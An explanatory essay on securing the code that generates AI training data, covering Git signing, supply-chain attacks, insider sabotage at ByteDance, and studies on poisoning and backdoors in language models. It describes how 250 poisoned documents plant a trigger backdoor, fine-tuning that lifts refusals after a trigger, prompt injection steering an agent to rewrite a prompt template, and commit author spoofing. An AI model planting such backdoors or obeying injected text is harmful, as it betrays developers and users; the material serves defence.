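# Signing and Authenticating the Code That Generates AI Training Data

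## How code generates training data, and how changes to it are recorded

A large language model learns from a body of text called training data. Early models learned almost entirely from books and web pages that people had written. Developers now also use programs to write new examples, rephrase old ones, attach labels and remove low-quality material. Data-generation code consists of the scripts, prompt templates, filters and settings used for this work.

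Anyone who can edit the code that generates training data can change what the model learns. Software teams already have ways to record every edit, check who made it, and have a second person review it before it takes effect. Most of these methods also work for data-generation code, but they don't cover some parts of the process.

### From source text to dataset files

*NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source NVIDIA framework whose stages are fairly typical. The developer first collects seeds, which may be documents, database layouts or questions. Samplers then draw values for attributes such as topic, difficulty or language, so that the examples vary in ways the developer has chosen. The code inserts the seed and the sampled values into a prompt template (a text with blanks) and sends the result to a generator model. Validators check the reply against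 rules, such as whether a database query is valid, and a second model, the judge, scores qualities that are hard to write as rules, such as relevance. The code saves the examples that pass these checks to dataset files in the format that the training program expects.

Filters discard much of the output before training. In one NVIDIA run, the framework produced 300,000 candidate examples of database queries and kept 96,500, so the filter strongly affected what the model would be trained on. Greco and colleagues write that teams without such a framework usually rely on "bespoke scripts and glue code", which other people find hard to interpret or reproduce.

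The settings can be short. A sample configuration in *CuratorKIT* (2026), a paper on another toolkit, uses about a dozen lines to specify the path of a source PDF, the names of a generator and a judge, two pass marks of 0.7, the export formats and an output folder.

Labelling works similarly. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA had a model sort paragraphs from court decisions into seven categories, such as facts or conclusion, and then balanced the number of examples in each. NVIDIA also built questions about court jurisdiction by filling templates with random names, states and types of claim. A last step mixes the datasets in fixed proportions.

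Code generates large volumes of training data. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) report in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* that the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text in preparing data for Trinity Large, a model from Arcee AI. About 6.5 trillion of those tokens came from rephrasing web pages, and the model trained on 17 trillion tokens. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA reports that filtered and synthetic web text made up about 49% of the first 15 trillion training tokens and 38% of the last 5 trillion. These percentages combine text that code generated with pages that people wrote and code selected, so they don't measure the generated share alone. *It's All Training* (2026) describes models trained only on generated text, nearly 80 billion tokens produced from 58,698 Wikipedia articles.

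Small parts of this code can have large effects on the trained model. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, rewrote the same web text with the same generator and varied only the prompt. The models they trained on the results had average scores from 11.8 to 15.3 across twelve benchmarks. Replacing the 1-billion-parameter generator with a 27-billion-parameter one did not improve the scores. Sampling weights matter too. *It's All Training* designed a fifth of its factual questions to be answered with a refusal, a correction or a hedge, because otherwise the data would have taught the model always to answer. Someone who wanted a more overconfident model could lower that fraction.

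### An example pipeline

Consider a small pipeline, invented for illustration. A repository (a folder whose full history a version-control program keeps) holds three files:

- `generate.py`, the script that calls the generator and the judge;
- `prompt.txt`, the template, which tells the generator to write a programming question and a worked answer from a page of a software manual;
- `settings.yaml`, which includes the filter setting: keep an answer only if the judge gives it at least 0.7 out of 1 for agreeing with the manual.

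The manuals are stored outside the repository. Ana writes changes to the three files and Ben reviews them. A continuous integration (CI) job, an automatic task triggered by code changes, then runs the script on a rented server. The script writes 1,000,000 examples to shared storage in 1,024 files, with about 977 examples per file, and a training job reads them from there.

If the filter passed the same share as in NVIDIA's database-query run, the script would have to generate about 3.1 million candidates. Ben can't read that many, and even the million that pass would take him about eight working years at a minute each. Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) write in *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper, that careful human review of training data after every transformation may be too expensive or infeasible. But Ben can read the three files in an afternoon, which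 is the practical reason for putting so much of the protection there.

### Recording a change

Suppose Ana finds the filter too strict and wants to lower the pass mark from 0.7 to 0.6. The team uses Git, a popular version-control program.

Ana saves her edit as a **commit**, a recorded change to the repository. According to O'Reilly's *Basic Git Concepts*, a commit holds the author, committer, date, message and a pointer to a complete snapshot of the files. Nearly every commit also points to its parent, the commit before it. Ana's commit message is "Lower pass mark to 0.6". Her own computer fills in the author's name, so the name alone doesn't prove who made the edit.

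**Hash.** A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. With the common SHA-256 function it is 64 characters long, whether the file holds one line or a million examples. When Ana changes 0.7 to 0.6, the hash of `settings.yaml` changes completely. Git uses hashes as names: a folder is stored as a list of the hashes of its contents, and a commit refers to the hash of the top folder. If H is the hash function, the identifier of the nth commit is roughly

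Cₙ = H(Tₙ, Cₙ₋₁, author, committer, date, message)

where Tₙ is the hash of the top folder and Cₙ₋₁ the identifier of the parent. Because each identifier depends on the one before, nobody can quietly rewrite last month's prompt template. The edit would change that month's identifier and every later one, and anyone who had kept a copy of the latest identifier would see the mismatch.

A **branch** is a separate line of work within the repository. Ana makes her commit on a branch named `lower-pass-mark`, but the CI job runs only the code on the default branch, `main`.

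GitHub's *About pull requests* defines a **pull request** as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch into another. When Ben opens Ana's pull request, he sees the old line with 0.7 beside the new one with 0.6. He can comment on that line, ask for a test run, or approve the change. Merging puts the change on `main`, and the next CI run uses it.

**Key pair and digital signature.** Ana's laptop generates two linked numbers, a private key that she keeps secret and a public key that she publishes. To sign something, her software combines its hash with the private key to produce a signature. Ben's computer checks the signature using the content and Ana's public key, and the check succeeds only if her private key signed exactly that content. If someone later changed her 0.6 to 0.2, the old signature would no longer match. Git can attach such a signature to a commit.

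An **access token** is a string that lets a program act as an account. The CI job uses one to fetch the code and upload the 1,024 files, because nobody is there to type a password. Software sends the token itself with each request, whereas a private key can stay on one device. Anyone who copies an ordinary token from a log file can use it until it expires or an administrator cancels it.

### Authentication, authorisation and integrity

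People often run these ideas together under "access", but they can fail separately.

Authentication means checking the identity of a person or program. When a request arrives with Ana's token, the hosting service treats it as coming from Ana's account. Authorisation means deciding what that account may do. For example, Ana may open a pull request but may not merge it until Ben approves. Integrity means that the files have not been altered. The script that the CI job runs should be, byte for byte, the one Ben approved.

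SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a set of security guidelines based on industry consensus, further divides integrity into source integrity and build integrity. Source integrity requires that a version of the code reflect its producer's intent, go through the expected process, and remain unmodified after acceptance. Build integrity requires that the finished product come from the correct, unmodified sources and dependencies. SLSA was written for software packages, but Chaudhuri and colleagues also treat a data transformation as a kind of build, which takes in code and source data and produces a dataset. On that reading, Ana's 1,024 files need both source and build integrity.

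A thief with Ana's token passes authentication, and also passes authorisation if her account can merge without approval. Because the thief adds a new commit without changing the old ones, the hashes in the repository remain consistent.

### Where someone could alter the examples

The table follows the example from the manuals to the model. "Covered" means that checking the code's signature would expose a change made after signing. It assumes that something, such as the CI job, performs the check, and it does not mean that the signed code is harmless.

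| Place | A possible alteration | Covered by signing the code? |
|---|---|---|
| Source material | A false passage in one of the manuals | No, since the manuals sit outside the repository |
| Generation script | A few lines that insert chosen answers | Yes |
| Prompt template and settings | An extra instruction; a pass mark of 0.2 | Yes in the repository; no if someone overrides them at launch |
| Imported packages | Hidden code in a new release of a library | Partly: the signature protects the list of packages, and any hashes in it, but cannot vouch for their contents |
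| Generator and judge models | A different model behind the same name | No, only the name in the settings |
| Machine that runs the script | A hidden program that edits the output | No |
| Stored data | A substitute for one of the 1,024 files | No |
| Training job | Another folder, other proportions, extra data | No, unless its configuration is signed too |

Signing the code fully covers one row of the eight and parts of two others. The remaining rows need their own controls.

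The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance issued with agencies from seven other countries, notes that hashes and signatures verify data only against the source. They do not reveal changes made to the data before publication, so if the source material includes a manual published with a false passage, the manual would still pass a hash check.

The models are easy to overlook because they look like a service rather than part of the code. Greco and colleagues list model endpoints (the addresses to which the script sends its prompts), remote tools, executable validators and plugins as trust boundaries, places where the pipeline depends on something outside its own data flow. These services can change while the dataset's specification stays the same, which can make it impossible to regenerate a dataset byte for byte. Ben therefore needs a record from the original run, because he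 can't count on catching a swapped file by rerunning the approved code and comparing hashes.

The natural record for stored data is a manifest, which lists each file and its hash. *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from the content-provenance standards group C2PA, recommends a similar top-level record for datasets that span many files. It also warns that an attacker can poison a model by tampering with the labels, the division into training and test sets, or the order in which the training job presents the data. Correct file hashes alone would not reveal a change in order. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that many training libraries let operators "sideload" new data or code into a run that has already started, which bypasses the stored files.

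### Who might do it

The cases below all come from SLSA's list of real attacks and concern ordinary software. Similar attacks could probably affect training data, because generating it relies on the same kinds of repositories, servers and storage.

An outsider with no account can still reach the source material and the imported packages. In the event-stream case, the attacker controlled an innocuous-looking dependency and published a malicious version with no matching change in its public source code. Ana's script would pick up such a release at its next update. Outsiders also break into servers. One attacker compromised the PHP programming language's Git server and injected two malicious commits. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders planted a program on the build platform that inserted malicious behaviour into each build. The SolarWinds attack matters more for the example, because everything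 in Ana's repository could be correct and signed while the CI server wrote something else to storage.

An attacker with stolen credentials can replace files without breaking into a system. In the Codecov attack, someone used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the storage that users downloaded from directly. In a data-generation pipeline, an attacker who copied the CI job's token could similarly overwrite a single file, such as file 317 of 1,024.

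Employees and contractors already have access to the code. A contractor for SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency project, pushed a commit that redirected funds to the contractor. According to SLSA, two-person review could have caught it. A signature would not have helped much, because a contractor with a valid key could have signed the commit.

An AI agent with write access is the newest addition to the list. Greco and colleagues designed their framework so that a person or an agent can write the configuration, and a team might well let an agent adjust `prompt.txt` overnight. The agent could make an honest mistake or pursue something its users did not ask for. It could also be misled by the material it reads. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes indirect prompt injection, in which a model mistakes part of its data for an instruction. A sentence planted in a software manual might then lead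 the agent to rewrite the template, which would let an outsider with no account change the repository. The commit would carry the agent's valid token and, if the agent held a signing key, a valid signature.

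## What a small unauthorised change can do to a model

A short edit to data-generation code can alter many training examples. Suppose someone adds a line to `generate.py` that inserts a chosen sentence into one example in every 4,000. The next CI run then writes about 250 altered examples among the million, scattered over the 1,024 files. Ben would see the line if he read the change. If he missed it, he would have to find the altered examples in the data or notice their effect on the trained model. Experiments on data poisoning (the deliberate corruption of training data) suggest that 250 examples can be enough to affect a model, and that they are hard to notice afterwards.

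### Forty-eight relabelled trucks

Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, attacked a classifier that identifies vehicles by their sound. The data came from MELAUDIS, a set of about 9,600 recordings of single vehicles at road junctions in Melbourne, each with one of six labels. About 8,100 (84.4%) are of cars and about 260 (2.7%) are of trucks. Dahme turned each recording into a spectrogram, a picture of its frequencies over time, and trained a small neural network on these. Without tampering, the network labelled 87.6% of the test recordings correctly.

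The imagined attacker can write to an unsigned part of the pipeline, such as the label files or the code that makes the spectrograms. The attacker relabels randomly chosen truck recordings in the training set as "car" and leaves the audio unchanged. Dahme tried three relabelling rates, with three training runs at each.

| Labels changed | Share of dataset | Overall accuracy | Test trucks labelled "car" (95% interval) |
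|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 87.6% | about 0% |
| 48 | 0.5% | 87.6% | 95.7% (88.4 to 100) |
| 96 | 1% | 87.4% | 94.9% (83.8 to 100) |
| 192 | 2% | 86.4% | 95.7% (92.0 to 99.4) |

On these figures, changing 48 labels made the network classify nearly every truck as a car, but overall accuracy stayed the same to one decimal place, so an operator who monitored only overall accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

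Dahme explains this with a bound. Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each class, weighted by how common the class is. If an attack lowers the accuracy on one class from a to a′, and that class has a share β of the test set, then overall accuracy falls by

β(a − a′) ≤ β

For trucks, the fall can't exceed 2.7 percentage points. Dahme says the bound holds for any network and any method of attack, but it requires that accuracy on the other classes doesn't get worse.

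The same arithmetic applies to Ana's dataset. Suppose 2,000 of her million examples are about file permissions, and a test of the trained model has the same mix of topics. An attack that ruined every answer about file permissions would lower the overall score by at most 0.2 points. A separate score for each topic would show the damage immediately, and Dahme likewise recommends per-class scores. Dahme's main remedy is to have software cryptographically sign the output of each stage before the next stage reads it.

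### Do the accuracy figures fit together?

The bound allows a small drop in accuracy, but Dahme reports no drop for 48 labels. If the clean network had recognised every truck, failing to recognise 95.7% of them would have lowered overall accuracy by 0.027 × 0.957, or about 2.6 points, to about 85.0%. Dahme rounds the share of trucks up to 3%, gets 2.9 points, and calls that smaller than the normal variation between training runs, but gives no figure for that variation.

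One possible explanation is that a network that rarely answers "truck" also mistakes fewer cars for trucks. Because cars are so common, correcting about 3% of them would make up for all the lost trucks.

Another is that the clean network was already bad at trucks and had little accuracy to lose. I.e. it may have been calling most of them cars before anyone touched the labels. Several of the numbers point this way:

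- A program that always answered "car" would score 84.4%, only 3.2 points below the clean network.
- The training set held about 182 trucks, so 48 changes left about 134 with the right label. A network that could tell trucks from cars would normally follow the majority.
- Changing two or four times as many labels did not raise the attack's success rate.

By comparison, the clean network misclassified about 0% of trucks as cars, according to the table. But that entry has no interval, unlike the others in its column, and the paper never reports the clean network's accuracy on trucks. Without that accuracy figure, it's hard to tell how much of the 95.7% the attack caused.

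In a second experiment, Dahme stamped a white square of 12 by 12 pixels on the relabelled spectrograms to see whether it would become a trigger for the wrong answer. The network classified 94.87% of test trucks as cars, with or without the square. Dahme concludes that a trigger is redundant when the class is rare. But as in the first experiment, the result would look the same if the network had never learned to recognise trucks.

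The samples are also small. The percentages fit a test set of 39 trucks (37 out of 39 is 94.87%), so a single truck changes the result by 2.6 points. The last row of the table can't be right as described, because it lists 192 relabelled trucks and the training set has only about 182. Dahme acknowledges that the study covers one compact network and that the small number of trucks partly explains the high success rate.

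The bound's arithmetic is correct, and it gives a good reason not to rely on average scores. The claim that 48 labels are enough needs a repeat experiment that reports the clean network's accuracy on trucks.

### 250 documents in a language model

The evidence is stronger for language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and others, measured how many documents it takes to plant a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text.

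The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained half of the models, including all of the largest, on about 20 tokens, or word pieces, per parameter, which is about 260 billion tokens for a 13-billion-parameter model. The other half were models of the two smallest sizes, trained on either half or twice as much text per parameter. The researchers inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the data. Each began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

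The team measured the attack's success by comparing the perplexity of each model's output (how hard the text is to predict) with and without the trigger. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was visibly degraded. The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents but worked at every size with 250, where the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. That model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but this gave it no apparent protection.

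Souly and colleagues found much the same in fine-tuning, the later stage in which a general model learns from a smaller set of examples to act as an assistant. This is closer to Ana's case, since questions with worked answers are typical fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The tampered model did about as well as an untampered one on standard benchmarks. It still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and usually refused those with a similar-looking phrase in its place. A tester who didn't know the trigger would probably find nothing wrong.

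Anthropic's account of the study says it is unclear how far these results apply to bigger models and more harmful behaviour, and that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that produce vulnerable code or bypass safety training. The models were also small by current standards. Trinity Large was trained on 17 trillion tokens, about 65 times as many as the largest model in the experiment.

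The backdoors may also fade. When the team continued training a model on clean text only, a backdoor that switched its output from English to German slowly weakened. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive realistic safety training. Adding clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor, however. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke and colleagues, November 2026) reports that in small models, adding clean data can sometimes produce a backdoor that the poisoned data alone would not have created.

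Anthropic also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen documents into a training set at all, rather than the number needed, because someone who posts text on the web can't be sure that a developer will collect it. An attacker who can edit `generate.py` doesn't face that difficulty. The study did not test tampering with a script, but I expect a given number of bad examples to have the same effect whether they came from a website or a line of code.

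### Searching the data afterwards

Suppose that 250 of Ana's million examples are bad and that Ben reads some of them at random. If N is the number of examples, b the number of bad ones and n the number Ben reads, his chance of meeting at least one bad example is approximately

P = 1 − (1 − b/N)ⁿ

For n = 1,000 this gives about 22%. At a minute per example, Ben would spend two working days and most likely find nothing. To reach 95% he would have to read about 12,000 examples, which would take 200 hours, or five working weeks, and he would expect to see only three bad ones. He would have to start again whenever the CI job produced a new dataset.

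The formula also assumes that Ben draws the examples from the whole dataset. Suppose an intruder put all 250 examples into file 317, and Ben chose 12 files at random and read each from start to finish. He would read about 11,700 examples, nearly as many as before, but his chance of opening the right file would be 12 in 1,024, or 1.2%.

All of this assumes that Ben recognises a bad example when he sees one. That is reasonable for half a page of random tokens, but much less so for a worked answer that recommends a slightly unsafe command or a correct answer with an odd phrase in it. If he recognised only one bad example in ten, he would need to read about 120,000 examples to have the same 95% chance of noticing a bad one.

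Automatic screening takes less work, and it doesn't have to be perfect. If a program discarded 90% of the 250 bad examples and mistakenly discarded 1% of the good ones, the team would lose about 10,000 good examples, an acceptable loss, and 25 bad ones would remain. That is well below the 100 documents that failed to plant a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. An attacker could respond by inserting 2,500 bad examples so that 250 survive. But Ben would then have a 92% chance of finding at least one in a sample of 1,000 unscreened examples. Screening and sampling together make a crude attack quite difficult.

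The 90% is the weak point in this calculation, because an attacker who knows or can guess what the screen looks for can write examples that pass it. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, meaning it behaves in ways its developers did not intend.

Anyone who can edit `generate.py` can also edit a screen that runs inside it. In Ana's pipeline, an attacker could insert the extra sentence after the judge has scored the answer, and every altered example would carry the original answer's pass mark. It therefore helps to run a second screen from a separate repository that the same account can't change.

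### The ByteDance intern

The best-documented case of an insider tampering with AI training happened in 2024 at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Many details are still disputed, and some of the best-known numbers were only rumours.

ByteDance has confirmed that it dismissed an intern in August 2024 for "maliciously interfering" with a training task, according to a South China Morning Post report on the lawsuit. In a disciplinary notice that November, the company gave his surname as Tian and said he had altered code to disrupt a research project's model training because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources. According to TechNode (2024), the company claimed that the interference happened in June and July and did not affect official projects or other business operations.

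According to rumours on Chinese social media, the sabotage involved more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these claims exaggerated, but it sued Tian for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology.

The first court to hear the case ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected the 8 million yuan claim and the demand for an apology, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending on 13 October 2026. Bloomberg saw a copy of the ruling and reported that the court also made Tian forfeit his wages, according to 凤凰网科技's *字节跳动前实习生田柯宇获近3000万美元融资，创办世界模型公司叫板李飞飞* (2026). Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his wages plus some of the company's legal costs, so the two penalties may overlap.

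In a podcast in October 2026, Tian admitted interfering with another intern's programs, said that it was wrong, and denied the larger accusations. A document by people who had worked on the affected projects then began to circulate, and three of them vouched for it by name. 凤凰网科技 checked the backgrounds of these three, which supports the document's authenticity but doesn't establish that its account is correct.

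| | ByteDance | Tian | The colleagues' document |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long | June and July 2024 | About five times in roughly ten days | About four months |
| What it affected | One research project | Another intern's experiments | An intern-led research project, then a larger video-generation project |
| How | Altered code | A program, written with GPT's help, that stopped or froze jobs | Altered data-loading code, plus files that interfered with other training steps |
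| Why | Unhappy with the allocation of resources | Objected to how the other intern treated people | |

According to the document, training runs on the video project kept failing from May to July in ways that were hard to reproduce. The researchers couldn't tell whether the hardware, data, settings or code was at fault, so they reran jobs on different machines and read logs. On 30 July someone noticed by chance strange edits to the data loader, the code that reads training examples from storage and passes them to the model. Login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used the affected machine. The next day the team found more suspicious code in Tian's own folder. These are allegations, and neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded to the document when 凤凰网科技 published its report.

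The reported damage was lost time and computing power. Chinese media often call the affair "poisoning", but none of these accounts describes a model learning a false fact or a hidden behaviour. The affair is evidence that an insider can interfere with training code and, if the colleagues are right, that a capable team can take months to notice. A backdoor might well take longer to notice, since it doesn't make training runs fail.

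According to the colleagues, the edits were in the software installed on one machine, so signed commits would not have exposed them unless a check had also compared the installed files with an approved copy.

IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) reports a second, cruder Chinese case. In September 2024, an engineer surnamed Wang logged in to his company's old server cluster and ran a command to delete another department's folder of AI models and their training data. The command ran for more than 17 hours before staff stopped it, and it affected about 89 terabytes. The company had already moved Wang's department to a new cluster and told its staff they no longer had permission to use the old one. Wang had acknowledged the message, but his old password still worked. He was sentenced to five years and ten months in prison and lost his appeal in June 2026.

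## How to sign a change, and what the signature proves

Ana has changed the pass mark in `settings.yaml` from 0.7 to 0.6 and is ready to commit. Git will record her name and email address, but it copies them from its configuration file on her laptop without checking them. If she signs the commit, Ben can check that her key was used.

### The author name is free text

Anyone can make a commit in Ben's name with one command:

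```
git -c user.name="Ben" -c user.email="ben@example.com" commit -m "Lower pass mark"
```

Git doesn't ask for a password when a user sets the author's email address, so an attacker can make a commit that appears to be someone else's. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (Sharma and Kancherla, 2025) demonstrates this with two GitHub accounts, an attacker's and a victim's. The attacker copied the victim's email address from a public repository, entered it in the Git settings and pushed (uploaded) a commit. GitHub matches commits to accounts by email address, so it displayed the victim's profile as the author. The commit appeared in neither account's activity overview, so the victim was unlikely to notice it.

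The 2021 attack on PHP used the same trick. On 28 March, PHP's official repository received a commit with the message "Fix typo". PHP.Watch's *git.php.net server compromised, move to GitHub, and delayed updates* (2021) shows that the author line, the committer line and a "Signed-off-by" line all named Rasmus Lerdorf, the founder of PHP. The commit added a backdoor that would have made a web server running the altered PHP execute any code a visitor sent after the word "zerodium" in a misspelled header, "User-Agentt".

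Nikita Popov, a leading maintainer, reverted the change about five hours later and revoked Lerdorf's access. Seven hours after that, a second commit, this time in Popov's name, restored the backdoor. A third maintainer removed it, and no PHP release contained it.

The maintainers first suspected that someone had broken into the Git server, and SLSA's list describes the case that way. Within ten days they had a different explanation. According to PHP.Watch's *Update to recent git.php.net incident* (2021), the server's logs showed that someone had logged in to the accounts `rasmus` and `nikic` and pushed the commits over the web. The attacker may have taken the passwords from a separate server that managed PHP's user accounts, which ran outdated software and stored passwords in a form that is easy to reverse. Putting a false name on a commit takes no skill, but the attacker needed a working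 login to push it.

An attacker can't use a stolen password to sign with Lerdorf's private key. If the server had refused unsigned commits, it would probably have stopped both pushes, as long as the attacker couldn't use the same password to register a new key. PHP encouraged signing after the attack but didn't require it. Three years later, in *Requiring GPG Commit Signing*, Rethans (2024) asked PHP's developers whether to make it compulsory, and one replied that they had thought it already was.

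### What Ana signs

When Ana commits, Git writes a short text. For her change it would look roughly like this, with the hashes shortened:

```
tree 8f1c02...
parent 2b7e91...
author Ana <ana@example.com> 1796115600 +0000
committer Ana <ana@example.com> 1796115600 +0000
gpgsig (her signature, several lines long)

Lower pass mark to 0.6
```

The layout follows an example in Git's manual. The long number is the time, in seconds since the start of 1970. The author wrote the change and the committer recorded it, so the two lines differ if, for example, Ben applies a patch that Ana sent him.

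The pass mark doesn't appear in this text, but the `tree` line holds the hash of the top folder, which depends on all three files. The `parent` line holds the hash of the previous commit, which depends on the earlier history.

A signature can't cover itself. Git therefore signs the text without the `gpgsig` field, inserts the signature, and then hashes the result to get the commit's identifier. With Tₙ for the tree's hash and Cₙ₋₁ for the parent's identifier, as before, and k for Ana's private key:

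Mₙ = (Tₙ, Cₙ₋₁, author, committer, dates, message)

Sₙ = Sign(k, Mₙ)

Cₙ = H(Mₙ, Sₙ)

The few hundred bytes Ana signs therefore determine the contents of every file in the repository and every commit that led to them.

Ana's signature covers more than she has read. Suppose an intruder gets an unsigned commit onto `main`, and Ana then starts her branch from there. Her signature is valid and covers the intruder's change along with her own, so a CI job that checked only the newest commit would accept both. The job needs to check every commit since the last one it accepted.

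### Signing and checking

Git can sign with several kinds of key. Ana uses an SSH key, the kind that many programmers already have for logging in to remote machines. She enters the first two lines once and the others for each change:

```
git config gpg.format ssh
git config user.signingkey ~/.ssh/ana_signing.pub
git add settings.yaml
git commit -S -m "Lower pass mark to 0.6"
```

The capital S matters because a lowercase `-s` only adds a "Signed-off-by" line, which is ordinary text, like the line in the forged PHP commit. The two are easy to confuse. The example in Sigstore's *Detailed Gitsign Usage* uses the lowercase letter, so it produces a signature only if the user has also set Git to sign every commit. Turning on that setting, `commit.gpgsign`, is the simplest way to avoid the mistake.

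To check the commit, Ben needs a list of the keys that the team accepts. Git calls this the allowed-signers file. Each line gives an email address and a public key:

```
ana@example.com namespaces="git" ssh-ed25519 AAAAC3Nza...
```

To check a commit, Ben runs `git verify-commit` followed by the commit's identifier. Git first looks up the signing key in the list and then tests the signature against the commit's bytes, as Git's developers explain. Without the list, Git has nothing to compare the key with. In an example from zerokspot (2023), a programmer's blog, Git's check of a commit in the name of Apple's chief executive stops with an error because the list file doesn't exist.

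| Ana's commit has | Git prints | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A signature from a listed key | Good "git" signature for ana@example.com, with the key's fingerprint | Success |
| A signature from an unknown key | Good "git" signature with the key's fingerprint, then "No principal matched" | Failure |
| No signature | Nothing | Failure |

The output for an unknown key also begins with "Good", because the signature matches the bytes. A script that searched the output for that word would accept a signature made with an unknown key. The script should check the exit code instead, which is the number a command returns to report success or failure.

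Git also doesn't compare the signer with the author. According to Git's documentation, the email address in the list serves only to identify the key. If Ben signs a commit whose author line names Ana, the check succeeds and prints Ben's address. If the team cares about the difference, the CI job has to compare the two. GitHub does part of this. According to Sharma and Kancherla, it rejects a signature if the committer's email address doesn't belong to the owner of the key.

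The team also has to decide where to keep the list. Git's documentation suggests that each developer keep a copy outside the repository, or that a central server generate one. A team that accepts only signed commits can also store it in the repository, so that only someone with a listed key can add another. In that case the CI job should use the list from the last commit it accepted. If it used the list in the commit under test, an attacker could add their own key to the list and sign that commit with it.

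### What a valid signature proves

If the check succeeds, Ben knows that someone or something able to use the private key that matches the listed public key signed exactly these bytes. He connects the key with Ana only because the team listed the public key under her address, so the team must have first received it in a trustworthy way. If Ana sent it by email, for example, someone who had taken over her mailbox could have sent a different one.

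The signature doesn't prove that Ana wrote the change or meant to make it. A thief may have copied her key, a malicious program on her laptop may have used it, or she may have signed without looking. The signature also doesn't prove when she signed, because the dates come from her computer's clock and she can set them to anything. A team therefore can't rely on those dates to decide which signatures predate a theft.

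The signature also doesn't prove that the change is harmless. Ana's signature would be just as valid on a pass mark of 0.2 as on one of 0.6, and if Lerdorf's key had signed the PHP backdoor, that signature would have been valid too.

A signing key may not even belong to one person. Mockus (2026), in *Claimed or Attested?*, studied the signatures in an archive of 5.9 billion public commits. Among keys that had signed for exactly two author names, he found 32,192 cases where an existing map of developers' aliases treated the names as different people. In 72% of those cases, the names had no email or name fragment in common, and Mockus concludes that two people were sharing a key. I think some of these were instead maintainers who applied and signed a colleague's patch, which would leave the same pattern, but in either case the key doesn't identify the author.

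A signature is still useful evidence after an attack. In March 2026 someone replaced commits in trivy-action, a security-scanning add-on for GitHub's CI system. Ginesin (2026), in *Git Hash Chain Malleability*, cites an analysis that used signature validity to distinguish the malicious commits from the originals.

### Where the private key lives

Since the check establishes only that the key signed, a lot depends on who can use the key. Git supports four common arrangements.

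| | Where the secret lives | How Ana replaces it | What a thief needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPG key | A file on her laptop or a smart card | She makes a new key, distributes it and revokes the old one | The file and its passphrase, or control of the laptop |
| SSH key | A file on her laptop or a security key | She makes a new key and the team edits one line of the list | The same |
| Company certificate | Usually her laptop or a smart card | The company issues a new certificate | Her key, or control of the system that issues certificates |
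| gitsign | In memory, briefly | She logs in again | Her login, or a browser that is already logged in |

**GPG** (GNU Privacy Guard) is Git's default. Its keys can have an expiry date, and their owners can revoke them. GitHub's *About commit signature verification* describes the set-up as more involved than for SSH. GPG also checks signatures differently, using a collection of other people's public keys called a keyring. By default, `git verify-commit` accepts a signature from any key in the keyring, even one that nobody has marked as trusted. The sample output for a good signature in Git's manual includes a warning that nothing shows the signature belongs to the owner. A team that uses GPG should therefore set `gpg.minTrustLevel`, which makes Git reject keys below a chosen level of trust.

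**SSH keys** are the simplest to create, and I'd choose them for a team as small as Ana's. GitHub lets users sign with the same SSH key they log in with, which is convenient, but someone who stole that key could both push a commit and sign it. In the PHP case, the attacker had only logins, so a separate signing key would have been a second obstacle.

**Company certificates** follow the S/MIME standard, which companies also use for signed email. An authority in the company vouches that a public key belongs to an employee, so Ben needs only the authority's certificate, not a line for each colleague. GitHub checks these signatures against the list of authorities that Mozilla's browsers trust. It is unlikely to recognise certificates from a company's private authority, so the company will have to check them itself.

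**gitsign** is part of Sigstore, an open-source project that tries to free developers from managing keys. When Ana commits, gitsign creates a temporary key pair and opens a browser window, where she logs in with an existing account such as Google or GitHub. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties the temporary public key to her email address and expires within minutes. gitsign signs the commit and discards the private key. According to Sigstore's *Gitsign*, the tool also records the signing details in Rekor, a transparency log (a record where anyone can add entries but nobody can remove them unnoticed). Ben can use the log to confirm that the commit was signed while the certificate was valid.

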